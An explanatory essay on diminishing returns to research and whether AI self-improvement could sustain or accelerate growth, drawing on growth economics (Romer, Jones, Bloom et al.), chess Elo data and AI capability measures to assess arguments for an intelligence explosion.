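# Can exponential growth continue without exponentially growing inputs? Diminishing returns, resource limits and the intelligence explosion

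## What the question is and why it bears on an intelligence explosion

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so going from one million to two million takes no longer than going from one to two. Several technologies have grown this way for decades, but in most cases the researchers, money, machines and electricity devoted to them grew exponentially too. Economists, and more recently people who study artificial intelligence, disagree about what would happen to a technology's progress if those inputs stopped growing. The question has become more pressing because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If they can speed up that research enough, AI might keep improving, even at a rising pace, with a roughly constant supply of chips, power and people. Otherwise, progress will slow when those supplies stop growing.

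Computer chips are the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or roughly 35 per cent a year compounded continuously. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared this growth with the industry's research effort, measured as its research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Farm yields show the same pattern but grow more slowly. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat have grown about 1.5 per cent a year since 1960, while research on better corn and soybean seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009.

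AI models have improved faster than either, and their developers have also increased their effort faster. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year for a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

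We can only infer whether chips would have kept improving if the research workforce had stayed at its 1971 size. Bloom and colleagues reason that if a constant number of researchers could sustain a constant growth rate, 18 times as many should have made chips improve 18 times as fast, but the growth rate hardly changed.

### Inputs, outputs and how one responds to the other

An input is anything people use to make progress, such as researchers, energy, data or money. An output is the thing whose growth they are tracking. The same thing can be both. Computing power, for example, is the output of the chip industry and an input to AI.

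A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, and a flow is what a period of work adds to it. For example, chip density is a stock, and the gain in density over a year is a flow. A research team of constant size still produces a flow, so progress can continue without growth in inputs. But if the team adds the same amount every year, the stock grows only linearly. Exponential growth requires each year's addition to grow in proportion to the stock.

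The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output caused by a one per cent change in the input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more researchers produce 0.6 per cent more improvements a year, the elasticity is 0.6. If it stays constant, doubling the researchers multiplies the number of improvements a year by 2 to the power 0.6, or about 1.5.

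Three quantities recur in discussions of AI.

- Training compute is the number of computing operations that go into training a model.
- Experimental compute is the computing power that developers spend on testing research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments.
- Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches the old level with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year.

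Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Part of this growth therefore comes from increasing an input, since the factor of 2.5 is just more money. If spending on hardware were held constant, a factor of 4.5 would seem to remain, but only if research on chips and algorithms kept its pace on a constant budget, and whether it would is the original question.

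### Four shapes of growth

The table follows four quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Shape of growth | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Faster than exponential, always finite | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
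| Singular | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | – | – |

Linear growth adds a constant amount per year. Exponential growth adds an amount proportional to the current level, so the doubling time never changes. In the other two rows the doubling time shrinks. Of these two, only singular growth would reach infinity at a definite date if its equation held for ever.

The singular row follows a toy example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) retells. Suppose machines take over the work of making computers faster. Each time they double computing speed, they also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The total time for all the doublings, 2 + 1 + ½ + …, is four years.

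Many economic models treat the yearly addition as the current level *A* raised to some power. An exponent of 1 gives exponential growth and any exponent even slightly above 1 gives singular growth, so in these models, all growth faster than exponential is singular. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this isn't true in general. If the addition is proportional to *A* times the logarithm of *A*, growth is faster than any exponential, but *A* stays finite at every date. The third row of the table is a curve of this kind.

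The shapes are hard to tell apart from early data. After one year, the linear quantity is at 1.5 and the exponential one is at 1.41, while the last two are both at 1.33. A forecaster with a year of measurements could not tell which of the last two curves the world was on, and might well think the linear one was the most promising.

People who use singular models generally don't expect anything to become infinite. Some limit will slow growth first, usually producing an S-shaped curve. They claim that the equation could describe a long period of growth before that happens.

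### Good's argument and its missing premise

The best-known case for runaway AI progress comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

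Most of Good's argument is hard to fault. If a machine outdoes people at every intellectual task, it outdoes them at designing machines. But an intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to yield enough further improvement, which Good did not state. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 on some scale designs a successor at 110, which designs one at 115, which designs one at 117.5, and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever reaches 120. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same objection, that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of some input that intelligence cannot replace.

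The premise is closer to explicit in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby "at many times the expense". He thought a "further small percentage increase in cost" would then buy the level of a baby Newton. People could teach that machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good was making a generous assumption about returns, that the step from ordinary ability to genius adds little to the cost.

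Good considered that it might be false. In a note to the essay, he raised the possibility that a brain beyond a certain size, like some firms and countries, would have problems of organisation it could not overcome, but he suggested that the evidence for this has more likely explanations. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. He used "explosive" to mean only progress far faster than in any science up to then, and did not mention infinity.

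### Three claims that need separate evidence

Sixty years later, discussions still tend to conflate three claims: that AI can do AI research, that progress then speeds up, and that this speed-up causes further speed-ups.

The claim that AI can do AI research has the most direct evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of approved code at the AI company Anthropic written by AI systems rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues' demanding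 test for the full claim requires AI to be able to make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost.

Passing that test would not by itself speed up progress. A company that replaced each researcher with a system of the same ability, speed and price would have fully automated its research but would progress at the same rate as before. Progress accelerates only if the automated workforce is larger, faster or better than the human one, and if the extra work is useful when, for example, experimental compute is scarce. Chan and colleagues think a large effect is plausible. They compare it to the reverse case, in which cutting the number of today's researchers to a tenth would probably slow AI progress dramatically.

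Even a large speed-up could fade. Suppose AI gives a company's research effort a one-time tenfold boost. Discoveries come faster for a while, but the easier ones run out and the pace falls back unless the resulting better AI adds enough effort to offset the harder problems. If it adds more than enough, the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that the growth rate rises even though human staff, chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed. This distinction matters when reading current data, because AI has been improving while all of those inputs were growing. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for progress to accelerate without growth in those inputs. They put the actual figure at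 around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and see signs that it is rising.

Sources define an intelligence explosion differently. Cunningham and colleagues mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. The second, looser definition is more useful, since "singular growth" already names the first. Under the looser definition, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. A self-sustaining acceleration could be too gentle to become dramatic for decades, or could stop after a brief spurt when one part of the research process fails to keep up. And a single very large boost to research could pack several years of progress into a few months and then fade, which would be an explosion that never sustained itself.

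### What depends on the answer

The answer affects whether limits on chips, power and money also limit AI progress. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year while training compute is growing fivefold, a gap that cannot last indefinitely. Some companies have increased their compute faster than world supply by outspending others. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that within a few years the top companies may hold so much of the world's AI compute that their share can grow little faster than total production. If progress needs exponentially growing inputs, it should slow around then, and a government that limited the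 supply of chips would also limit AI progress. If better software can replace additional hardware, AI progress could speed up even as data centre construction slows.

Growth could continue without growing inputs in two ways. The first is for returns not to diminish. Many economic models assume that a constant number of researchers can raise productivity by a constant percentage forever, because each discovery makes the next one easier to the same degree that it uses up the supply. This assumption is fragile, as an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, stresses about models of this kind. If the crucial exponent is slightly below 1, growth fades, and if it is slightly above 1, growth accelerates without limit. The record of chips and crops is also evidence against the assumption. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that replaces it with returns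 that fall as technology advances.

The other way for exponential growth to continue is for its output to become an input. Something like this happened over most of the past million years, when better technology fed more people, who then produced more technology. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the population's growth rate over that span was roughly proportional to its size. Ideas may have been getting harder to find throughout, but better technology also increased the number of people looking for them.

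AI could close a similar loop much faster. If researchers double the efficiency with which AI runs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could sustain a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. At the present pace of efficiency gains, the AI workforce would then grow a hundredfold in months or years, while the American research population took seven decades to grow that much. This could happen despite diminishing returns, because the research effort would keep growing, driven by AI progress itself rather than by outside inputs. But research needs more than labour. Better algorithms do not produce more chips for experiments, and a large training run can take three months or more, however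 many AI researchers there are.

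## How exponential growth in compute can produce linear growth in scores

Chess programs improved steadily for about sixty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. The Elo scale rates chess players and predicts results from the difference between their ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent, with a draw counting as half a win. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average from 1957 to 2019, while their computing power grew 38 per cent a year. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of about 242 points.

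Much of this follows from how the programs play. They look ahead through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies with each move. If each side always has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead (counting both sides' moves) means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Looking two moves further ahead therefore takes a hundred times as much compute.

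In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used the chess record to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. On the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, he suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a designer's intelligence would bring only linear gains in design ability. He assumed that intelligence *I* rises each year by an amount proportional to the logarithm of *I*. A machine that went from 10 to 10,000 on his scale would then improve only four times as fast, and over a time *T* intelligence would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

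Felten said that nobody can be sure machine design works this way, though he found it very plausible. The chess record can't show whether it does, because it relates compute to skill, while his equation relates skill to the rate of further improvement. Felten also assumed that the logarithm sets the amount added each year. If it set the percentage instead, the yearly gain would be *I* log *I*, and growth would be faster than exponential.

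### Five tasks and their limits as evidence

Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern outside chess.

| Task | Measure | Change with ten times the compute | Data points | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | 104 | 49% |
| Protein folding | Match to the true structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 | 5 | 87% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error, °F | −0.33 | 22 | 94% |
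| BP's offshore exploration | Share of wells that find oil | +43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

Some rows are much weaker than others. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded only five usable figures for compute. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At the estimated 43 points per tenfold increase, that growth alone would add well over 200 percentage points to its success rate. The estimate makes sense only when combined with a second one, that success with a constant amount of compute fell 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out.

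The effect of compute is also hard to separate from that of better methods, since both improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues argue that compute is the cause, because engineers in these fields test how much extra computing improves results before paying for it. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, expected a tenfold gain in speed to add 200 points, close to the 242 in the historical record. But a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, so methods must have contributed a great deal.

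The paper contrasts its results with the power laws that economists usually assume, in which output is proportional to an input raised to a fixed exponent. But its own power-law estimates fit about as well as its logarithmic ones, worse for chess and better for Go. The exponents are very small, between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute raises a score by 12 per cent. Over the available range, such a power law looks much like a logarithm, although exponentially growing compute would produce slow exponential growth in scores under the power law and linear growth under the logarithm.

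### Whether smarter designers make proportionately better designs

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the crucial assumption in Good's argument the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent again, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to leave humans far behind. The argument could also rest on a specific ability such as programming, rather than a single quantity called intelligence, if better programmers could build still better programmers and other important abilities rose along with it.

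Chalmers's main evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though, he suggests, their capacities for design differed only slightly. Thorstad (2024) makes two good objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, the example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Calling the difference between Turing and other people "small" also assumes a scale on which to measure it.

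Chalmers conceded that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some other, perhaps a logarithmic one. If three generations of machines score 100, 110 and 121, each is 10 per cent above the last, as the thesis requires. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), the same machines score 2.000, 2.041 and 2.083. The gains are now 2.07 per cent and 2.03 per cent, so returns appear to diminish. Chalmers's answer was to allow only measures that match our intuitive idea of intelligence, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another or only slightly more intelligent.

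In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets by using its improved abilities to improve itself. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron releases more than one further neutron on average and dies out if it releases fewer. His case for a "fizzle" was the logarithmic argument that Felten later made, but he thought human evolution was evidence against it. By his dates, our ancestors took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had become drastically harder to find, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. Evolution made this progress without getting any smarter, so Yudkowsky reasoned that a mind that could direct its own improvement,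 and do so better after each gain, should improve at an accelerating rate.

One objection is that natural selection may have favoured intelligence more and more strongly, hiding the diminishing returns. Yudkowsky thought selection probably did intensify, but that genetics limits how much this could hide. A mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population. Even a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. If later improvements had brought tiny advantages, evolution would have almost stopped.

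That limits how far reproductive advantages could have fallen, but small gains in ability could have brought large reproductive rewards if people strongly preferred slightly cleverer mates, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. His evidence that ability rose steadily comes partly from brain size, and nobody knows how much intelligence a given volume of brain adds. He also expected engineers to find every stage easier than natural selection did, but their advantage could be large at first and small later. His argument makes a sudden wall just above human ability less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about returns many orders of magnitude higher.

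Thorstad's main complaint is that defenders of an intelligence explosion assume far more growth than their arguments support, and he bases it on this gap between growth in compute and growth in scores. He uses the results of Thompson and colleagues to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, so exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow even faster. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to supply a measure that shows exponential improvement.

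### The logarithm inside a chess rating

Such a measure exists for chess. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that an Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's underlying strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them, and every 400 rating points multiplies those odds by ten.

| Rating lead | Odds | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
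| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

If a program gains 400 rating points per decade against a fixed opponent, its rating grows linearly, its odds grow exponentially and its share of the game points flattens out, although all three measure the same results. Historically, ratings rose 37.6 points a year, so the odds grew about 24 per cent a year. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds by four. Returns to compute still diminish when output is measured in odds, since the odds rise less than tenfold, but exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in output. At the same rate, Thorstad's 33-million-fold increase would add about 1,800 rating points, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35,000 to one.

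Felten responded to this objection within days of his first post. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he agreed that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, or the reverse, and that both predict the same results. He still thought Elo was the natural measure of skill, because chess officials chose it to classify human players and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 Elo points wide. That is a fair reason to use Elo to describe chess players, but neither Elo nor the odds of winning can show how much faster a more capable machine would do research, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion. The exponential version meets Thorstad's request for a measure, but he also asks why gains on any such measure should bring proportionate gains in the ability to design machines, and chess results can't explain that.

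### Loss, capability scores and time horizons

The main measures of AI progress have the same ambiguity. Developers first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, it has fallen by 5 per cent, but the probability the model gives to the right token has risen by about 10.5 per cent on average. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, these gains multiply to a factor of about 10 to the power 43. Neither figure measures how much more useful the model has become.

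Thorstad cites research in which loss follows a power law in compute, and takes it as further evidence against explosive growth. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.05, for example, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. But whether ability also shows diminishing returns depends on how it changes as loss falls, which the power law doesn't describe. Loss also can't fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable, so it could level off while small reductions still mattered.

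The Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to a chess rating. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a constant factor, as a gain of 400 Elo points does in chess. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce the known scores.

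The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. The original paper sets zero at the difficulty of one chosen benchmark, and the published index uses other units. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, but calling GPT-5 66 per cent more capable would be meaningless, since moving the zero would change the percentage. Differences between scores are more informative. The best models' scores rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. A single number also hides variation between benchmarks. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images.

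METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by human working time instead. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of computer tasks and which of those tasks a model can complete. The model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracked the logarithm of this horizon well. On their fitted curve, the steady gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the horizon growing 7.6-fold a year, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a 48-fold increase. Largely the same models therefore show linear progress in capability scores and exponential progress in time horizons.

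### What a change of scale cannot alter

Some findings don't depend on the choice of scale. If progress suddenly becomes twice as fast, the slope doubles at that moment on any smooth scale. Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method could reliably detect a doubling within two or three months. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability also doesn't depend on the number assigned to that level. They estimate that better software reduces this compute about sixfold each year. Independence from the scale is a strong reason to study algorithmic efficiency, although a sixfold gain in efficiency need not mean a sixfold gain in usefulness.

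A limit on a score can remain after the score is rescaled. In chess, perfect play limits how high ratings can go. Felten cited research that put a perfect player's rating at around 3600. At the time, he thought the best program might be near 3500. If ratings stop at that limit, the odds of beating any fixed opponent also stop growing.

A quantity that reaches infinity by a finite date also does so after a change of scale, provided that both scales go to infinity together. In Solomonoff's example of machines that speed up their own development, computing speed *A* starts at 1, follows the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*²/4, and would be infinite at year four. Replace *A* with its natural logarithm *B*, and the equation becomes d*B*/d*t* = e^*B*/4. *B* is much smaller than *A* along the way, but it also reaches infinity at year four. The logarithm of ordinary exponential growth is a straight line,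 which never reaches infinity. So the choice between a scale and its logarithm can make returns look constant or diminishing, but it can't change whether growth reaches infinity by a finite date.

One measure of a model's ability can become infinite while another stays finite. Suppose a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, measured in human working time. If it gets through an hour safely 90 per cent of the time, it will complete half of all tasks that are 6.6 hours long, so its time horizon is 6.6 hours. At 99 per cent the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99.9 per cent it is 693. If the error rate fell steadily from 10 per cent to zero over five years, reliability would rise only from 90 to 100 per cent, but the horizon would become infinite in year five because the model would never fail.

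*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to a singularity in physics that comes only from the choice of coordinates. A model with an infinite time horizon would be a remarkable achievement, since it would be completely reliable on tasks of the kind tested, however long. But it could still be poor at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas, if the tasks didn't require these abilities, and another system could still solve much harder problems with far less compute.

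## Why steady progress has needed growing research effort

Economists have two standard equations for how research improves technology, and they disagree about what a research staff of constant size can achieve. Paul Romer published the more optimistic one in 1990:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L* *A*

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures their productivity. Each researcher adds more when *A* is higher, because everyone can build on past ideas without using them up. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of δ times *L*. If 100 researchers produce 2 per cent growth this year, they will produce 2 per cent every year, and 200 would produce 4 per cent.

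As Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) recount in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Romer recognised that growth would stall if a larger stock of ideas made new ones harder to find, but he saw no sign of this in recent history. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that American research effort had multiplied while economic growth had not sped up, as Romer's equation implied it should. Jones's own equation adds two exponents:

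d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

- The duplication exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, it raises the pace only 1.4-fold, because people repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.
- The difficulty exponent β (beta) measures how strongly further proportional progress gets harder as technology advances. At β = 1, a given staff adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. With β = 0 and λ = 1, the equation becomes Romer's.

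### Growing and constant research staffs

Dividing Jones's equation by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *g*:

*g* = δ *L*^λ / *A*^β

For *g* to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at λ times *n* and the bottom at β times *g*. Setting these equal gives the steady growth rate:

*g* = λ *n* / β

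If λ and β are both 1, improving technology by 35 per cent a year requires research staff to grow by 35 per cent a year too. If λ is still 1 but β is only 0.2, staff growth of 7 per cent a year is enough. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, *r*, matters more than either exponent alone.

Neither δ nor the size of the staff appears in the result, so doubling either one doesn't change the steady growth rate, though it leaves technology permanently more advanced than it would have been. In Romer's model, doubling either one would permanently double the growth rate.

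If the staff stops growing, *n* is zero and so is the steady growth rate. But progress doesn't stop. With a constant staff, the solution of Jones's equation is

*A* = *A*₀ (1 + β *g*₀ *t*)^(1/β)

where *A*₀ and *g*₀ are the level and growth rate at the start. Technology keeps advancing, but eventually as a power of time instead of exponentially. The table shows what happens to a technology that was growing at a continuous rate of 35 per cent a year when its research staff stopped growing.

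| β | Eventual shape of growth | Level after 10 years (start = 1) | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential | 33 | 35% |
| 0.2 | Fifth power of time | 14 | 21% |
| 0.5 | Square of time | 7.6 | 13% |
| 1 | Linear | 4.5 | 7.8% |
| 3 | Cube root of time | 2.3 | 3.0% |

At β = 1, technology grows by 35% of its starting level every year, so after ten years it is 4.5 times that level, compared with 33 times if growth had stayed exponential. The slowdown is gradual, and with a small β it could take years to notice. λ makes no difference in this table because it matters only when staff size changes.

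### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues tested Romer's assumption. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If Romer was right, this ratio should be constant.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as the number of people that research spending could have hired. It divides the spending by skilled pay, using the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Dividing by consumer prices instead would have overstated the growth in research effort, because researchers' pay rises faster than prices as the economy gets richer, so the same inflation-adjusted budget hires fewer of them. Using pay also gives less weight to less able recruits, if they earn less.

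| Case | Period | Effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 0.2 |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7.2 |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 | 6.3 |
| Cotton seed | 1969–2009 | 11 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6.1 | 12 | 6.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | – |
| Cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 | – |
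| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | – |
| Listed firms (sales) | Three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 3.4 |

The chip figures are based on spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, with patents used to estimate how much of it went to semiconductors. The narrowest count gives an 8-fold rise in effort and the broadest a 26-fold rise. The crop figures also depend on what counts as research. Including work on pesticides and other crop protection cuts the rise in effort for corn from 23-fold to 5-fold, and makes cotton the only case where research productivity rose.

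Medicine needed other measures, so for drugs Bloom and colleagues measured output as the number of new drugs American regulators approved each year. For diseases, they compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of scientific publications, or of publications on clinical trials alone. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, which shows that discoveries can become easier for a time before they become harder. In 1985 each trial publication was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one.

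The figures for firms are the least convincing, since sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas. The main sample also left out decades in which a firm's growth was negative. When Bloom and colleagues included these cases with a token growth rate of 1 per cent, research productivity still fell 7.9-fold over three decades, compared with 9.2-fold in the main sample.

Testing Romer's assumption requires both the case studies and the figure for the whole economy, because either one alone leaves a way to defend it. In the late 1990s, several economists proposed that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products. Romer's equation could then hold for each product, with a constant number of researchers on each. The case studies count against this, because research effort rose sharply within single products. The assumption could also hold for the whole economy if every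 product ran into diminishing returns but new products kept replacing old ones, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. In that case, research productivity across the economy should have held up, but it fell by half about every 13 years.

Bloom and colleagues concede that research on entirely new products might have constant productivity if all the additional researchers went into improving existing ones. They think this is unlikely, since a growing population should also put more people to work on new products.

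### Why chips improved so much faster than crops

Chip research has by far the lowest β in the table. Its productivity fell quickly because chips improved so quickly. Density grew 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell 7 per cent, so β is 0.2 (7 divided by 35). Bloom and colleagues suggest that the industry kept adding researchers because demand for better chips grew fast enough to pay for them.

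These estimates assume that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, an 18-fold rise in staff would count as only a 4.2-fold rise in effective research, and β for chips would be about 0.1. The ratio λ/β would stay the same, because it equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of its research staff. This ratio is about 5 for chips and, based on the estimated β, about 0.3 for the whole American economy. The case for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on estimates of this ratio for AI software.

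Jones's equation also gives a rough estimate of how much chips would have improved if the industry's research staff had stayed at its 1971 size. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, chip density would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three-million-fold, and its growth rate would have fallen from 35 to 9 per cent a year. That is still a lot of progress, but far less than under Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years.

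### Whether the count of researchers is right

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) make the strongest criticism of the chip figures in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They start from the narrow count, an 8-fold rise in effort, and halve it by assuming that semiconductor research now serves twice as many purposes besides denser processors. They then suppose that the best engineers moved to software, so that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability and had a quarter as many ideas, which would cancel the remaining fourfold increase. If bureaucracy also made research twice as hard, ideas for denser chips would have become easier to find.

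Only the 8-fold figure comes from data on the industry, and Guzey and colleagues themselves say that a constant number of chip researchers is implausible. Bloom and colleagues replied that rejecting their finding requires believing that the number of equally able people working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005. The exercise does show that the size of the increase is uncertain. An 8-fold rise would lower β to about 0.14, and a 4-fold rise to about 0.09. Nobody has shown, either, that pay tracks researchers' ability closely enough to justify the adjustment that Bloom and colleagues rely on.

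Fort and colleagues question whether growth has slowed because ideas are harder to find. They linked patents to census records of American firms and found that the number of patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. It also rose when they weighted patents by outside citations or counted only breakthroughs. A firm that raised its research spending by 1 per cent gained about 0.26 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent at the end. The link between patents and growth in sales per worker stayed about as strong as before. The researchers conclude that other forces, such as weaker spillovers between firms, have held growth back.

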